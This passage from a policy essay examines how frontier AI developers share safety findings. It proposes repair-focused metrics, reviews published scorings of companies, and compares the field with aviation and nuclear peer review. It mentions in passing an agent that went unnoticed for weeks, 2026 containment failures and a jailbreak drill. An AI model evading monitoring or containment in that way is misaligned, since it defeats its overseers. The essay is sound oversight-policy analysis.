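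The agent would still have gone unnoticed for up to 54 days. To shorten that time, the developer has to monitor its models while they work and search old records whenever a new kind of incident is discovered, even at a rival. A developer that receives a general warning should finish that search within 30 days and tell the sender whether it found anything. The sender can then pass the answer on to the outside testers, who may be running the same models.

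## Checking whether the arrangement works

The members, meetings and reports of a sharing arrangement are easy to count, but the totals are a poor measure of safety. A company can join and share nothing, and a flaw can remain unfixed even after a meeting where everyone learned more about it.

Counts of reports are especially misleading, because a rise can mean more danger or more candour. Suppose a group of developers has 200 near misses in a year and staff report one in ten, so the exchange receives 20 reports. The next year there are 100 near misses, but staff have learned that nobody gets punished for reporting, so they report six in ten. The exchange now receives 60 reports, three times as many as the year before, even though the number of near misses has halved.

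Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing what share of near misses people report. An outside reviewer could read a random sample of each developer's test logs, count the near misses, and check how many were reported to the exchange. Dividing the number of reports by that share gives an estimate of the total, here 20 ÷ 0.1 = 200 near misses in the first year and 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100 in the second. The estimate leaves out anything the logs don't record. Outsiders can't make even this estimate for the Frontier Model Forum's exchange, because its account of the first year gives no totals.

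### Four better measures

The following measures track findings from discovery to repair:

- *Time to fix everywhere* is the number of days between the first record of a finding and the day the last affected body has a working fix in place. Findings that are still open count at their current age, because leaving them out would make a slow year look fast.
- The *ownership rate* is the share of findings for which, within 24 hours, every risk has an owner that has accepted the job in writing.
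- The *repeat rate* is the share of new findings that describe a failure another participant had already shared at least 30 days earlier.
- The *drill pass rate* is the share of unannounced drills in which the right person at every recipient takes the right step in time.

Suppose CAISI's tester records the flaw in Larch's pump controller on March 1, Alder blocks the phrasing on March 3, and Larch releases a fix on March 15. Of the 50 water plants that use the controller, 45 install the fix by March 29, and the last does so on June 9. Alder can truthfully say that it took two days, and Larch that it took 14, but the time to fix everywhere is 100 days. The longer figure matters because an attacker needs only one unprotected plant.

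A drill can use a harmless invented finding, such as a jailbreak that works only on a model set up for the purpose. One person at each body knows about the drill and stops it before anyone disconnects a real system. The message reporting the finding should sometimes arrive on a Friday night. A drill like this could have shown that Services Australia checked its security inbox only once a day, before OpenAI's warning sat there unread.

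Here are two invented years of results for one exchange:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Findings received | 40 | 60 |
| Fixed everywhere within 30 days | 28 (70%) | 30 (50%) |
| Every risk owned within 24 hours | 30 (75%) | 36 (60%) |
| Repeats of a known failure | 8 (20%) | 6 (10%) |
| Drills passed | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Sharing grew by half, and warnings seem to be getting through better, since the repeat rate halved. But the participants managed about 30 quick repairs in both years, which suggests that their repair staff are at capacity. If so, more reports would mostly lengthen the queue, and additional funding should go to people who write and install fixes.

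The drill results are weaker evidence. An exchange with an even chance of passing each drill would pass at least three out of four about 31 percent of the time, so the improvement may be luck.

Participants can also game these figures. A company may mark a flaw as fixed once it releases a patch, even if few customers have installed it, or name an owner who has no power to act. An outside reviewer should therefore pick a few closed findings each year and call the plants to check them.

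### How outsiders have scored the companies

Nobody appears to have published these measures for frontier AI. Researchers have instead scored what companies promise and disclose.

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to share information about risks with other companies and governments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers independently answered every question for every company, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the answers at first and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent.

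Four of the questions concerned sharing. All 16 companies belonged to a forum for sharing, because all had joined a consortium run by CAISI's predecessor. Nine met the criterion for sharing with other companies, and seven met the criterion for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the criterion for sharing with governments.

A failing score may only mean that a company didn't disclose what it did, since the companies had not promised to publish most of this information. A passing score can also be weak evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic received passing scores for sharing with governments because of their 2024 testing agreements, which don't show that any particular finding was shared.

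Stelling and colleagues scored written promises instead, in their December 2025 review of 12 companies' safety frameworks. They used 65 criteria, each on a scale from 0 (not mentioned) to 100 percent, and gave vague wording such as "may" less credit than a firm commitment. The median company scored 18 percent overall. On sharing information with other companies and governments, the scores were:

| Score | Companies |
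| --- | --- |
| 90% | Anthropic, G42 |
| 75% | Amazon |
| 50% | Google DeepMind, NVIDIA |
| 25% | Meta, xAI, Cohere |
| 10% | OpenAI, Microsoft, Naver |
| 0% | Magic |

G42 is an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. The reviewers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped write its framework, as they disclosed.

OpenAI was one of the two companies that met the government-sharing criterion in the White House study, yet it scored 10 percent here. Its framework mentioned working with government and industry without specifying what it would share. OpenAI and Microsoft had also signed the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement by then. A low score for a framework is therefore poor evidence that a company shares little, and a high score isn't proof of sharing either.

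The forum's agreement came after the White House study's cut-off date. Google and Microsoft also signed testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026, so at least four of the 16 companies would now meet the study's standard for government sharing. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that Stelling and colleagues had scored, and dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short.

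California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. The threat of a fine makes existing promises more credible, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less.

The more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Seven experts graded nine companies for the institute, using evidence up to June 3. For information sharing, Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, Meta a D+ and the other five a D or D−. These grades cover much more than sharing findings. Their ten indicators include whether a company publishes its models' standing instructions, supports safety laws, answered the institute's survey and endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. Only one directly concerns reporting serious incidents and notifying governments.

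The experts also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. However, a company could retreat from a promise to pause and still keep a promise to share.

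### How experts ranked sharing in July 2026

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked experts which projects would do most for AI security. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society rated the importance of each project from 1 to 5. Seven others rated the effort each would take, and the researchers counted existing work on it. They then calculated:

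cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

"Information and incident sharing" came second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. But the researchers had merged three projects under that heading, and the two rankings belong to different ones:

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government gives developers intelligence about threats to them | 46.75 | 0.14 |
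| A body for sharing across industry and government | 37.89 | 0.08 |
| Protocols for reporting security incidents | 32.50 | 0.59 |

Government intelligence ranked second and reporting protocols sixth. A sharing body, the project most like a clearinghouse, ranked seventh in importance and low in cost-effectiveness. Its low cost-effectiveness may partly reflect how many people already work on the problem. To use invented numbers, a project with an importance of 40 and an effort of 10 scores 4 if nobody else is working on it, but 0.4 if nine other groups are.

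The exact ranks are also sensitive to individual ratings. Before averaging, the researchers converted a rating of 5 into 100 points and a rating of 4 into 10, to match the descriptions they had given the experts. If all 14 experts rated a project, changing one expert's rating from 4 to 5 would raise its average by 6.4 points, and first and second place were only 0.14 points apart.

Several authors work for Irregular, a company that sells AI security tests, and they disclosed this. The conflict of interest matters less for their recommendations on sharing than for those on testing and auditing. The ranking records what a small group of experts thought worth doing and is not evidence that sharing reduces harm. The best place to look for that evidence is in industries that have been sharing for decades.

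### Protected reports and pooled data in aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, began building its voluntary reporting programmes in the late 1990s. Pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and others can report their own mistakes without punishment, although recklessness and flagrant violations still bring legal action. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes a crew who landed on a taxiway in 2017 and reported themselves. They explained that they had seen only the taxiway lights, because a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights. The airport could then remove the hazard before another crew made the same mistake.

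Since 2007 the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme has pooled such reports with other flight data. MITRE, a non-profit that neither flies airliners nor regulates them, analyses the data. Participants get findings from the combined data with the sources' identities removed, according to NBAA, the business aviation association. By 2018 the operators contributing data accounted for 99 percent of American commercial airline operations.

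Pooling revealed, for example, that cockpit alarms warning of nearby ground often went off when there was no danger, and that pilots were learning to ignore them. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a joint body of government and industry, developed two remedies, and reports of false alarms fell. FAA inspectors also check whether each airline has considered the risks that CAST and ASIAS identify, and may watch an airline more closely if it hasn't. The Frontier Model Forum has described no comparable follow-up for its exchange.

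The risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. MITRE's programme manager for ASIAS credits CAST, while the FAA also credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities. The FAA's broader explanation is more plausible, since nobody can compare these airlines with identical ones that did not share safety data.

Pooled data can't explain most of the fall either, because ASIAS began only in the second-to-last year of that period. The starting point may also make CAST look more effective than it was. CAST was founded after two crashes in 1996 that killed 340 people, according to ASIAS, and if the baseline includes such a bad year, some improvement was likely anyway. The record is good evidence that rivals can share safety data for decades, but weaker evidence of how many lives this saved.

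On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. Gizmodo reported that investigators counted 15,214 earlier close approaches between aircraft, 85 of them serious, and that reviewers had looked at such events case by case. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates accidents, found in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* that the FAA had not analysed the data sufficiently or acted in time.

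The Army, which shared the airspace, was also largely outside the system. It had no programme to monitor flight data from its helicopters near major airports, and it took little part in safety reporting. The board's chair, Homendy (2026), listed the lack of proactive data sharing among the safety issues in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. Poor access to data on close approaches hindered both industry and government, according to the board's report, as quoted by FedScoop. Even the investigators' request for more detailed data stalled at the FAA, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*.

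The investigators also found that the failure to act dated back to a near-collision in 2013. The time to fix was more than 11 years when measured from then.

### Peer review in nuclear power

American reactor owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Roughly every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other companies' plants visits each site. They watch crews at work, inspect equipment and review how the plant has used lessons from elsewhere. This review is close to measuring the repeat rate.

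INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and gives the result privately to the company's chief executive. Chief executives also meet every year, so one whose company runs a plant badly has to face people who know the plant's grade.

INPO's grade also affects the premiums that owners pay to insure their plants against damage. Their insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, is a mutual company that they own together. Federal law also requires all reactor owners to contribute if an accident at one plant harms the public and the damage exceeds that plant's insurance. Each owner therefore has a financial reason to want the others' reactors to be safe.

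Peer pressure has sometimes worked only with government backing. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but it did not improve enough. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sharply criticised the company's management, and its top executives left.

Peer reviews can also miss serious faults. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant whose 1977 warning never reached Three Mile Island, found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid. Neither INPO's reviews nor the NRC's inspections had caught it in time.

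Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer in the two decades after INPO's founding. As in aviation, it is hard to say how much peer review contributed, because the NRC tightened its rules over the same period and owners lose money whenever a reactor stands idle. INPO's secrecy, which encourages frank criticism, also keeps outsiders from checking its work.

### Which of these conditions frontier AI shares

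| Condition | Airlines | Reactors | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protection for honest reports | FAA programmes | Confidential reviews | Contracts and company policies, with no general legal shield |
| A body that pools findings | ASIAS, with MITRE as analyst | INPO | Frontier Model Forum, for its members |
| A regulator that can stop unsafe operation | FAA | NRC | The European Commission for its own market; no dedicated American regulator |
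| A price for a bad review | Closer inspection | Higher premiums | None |
| Shared losses after one company's accident | Nervous passengers | Shared insurance costs and pressure to close plants | Probably public anger and stricter laws |

Frontier AI has some of the features that helped the older industries. A few companies build most of the leading models, and the models are similar enough that one company's failure is often useful information for the others. Developers also have plenty of near misses to learn from, as the containment failures of 2026 showed.

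Competition is a bigger obstacle in AI than in nuclear power or aviation. When INPO began, most electricity companies had regional monopolies, so they didn't lose customers by helping another plant. Airlines do compete, but a report about false cockpit alarms gives their rivals no commercial advantage. In AI, a report on how testers brought out a model's hacking skill may help a rival build a better model.

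Pooled AI findings also have to be shared with fewer people than aviation reports, because criminals could use them, and this makes public checking harder. The technology changes faster too. Airlines and power companies use the same equipment for decades, but a developer may replace a model within months, before anyone has enough data to tell whether a safeguard works.

Developers could copy some of the missing conditions without waiting for Congress. They could let a neutral analyst hold the pooled findings, as MITRE does, and promise not to punish staff who report honest mistakes. They could also start a mutual insurer that sets premiums according to peer reviews and unannounced drills. The insurer couldn't cover the worst catastrophes and would have few past claims on which to base premiums, but it could charge a developer more for repeating a failure after a warning. Someone would still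 need the power to stop a developer that would rather pay the higher premium than fix the problem.
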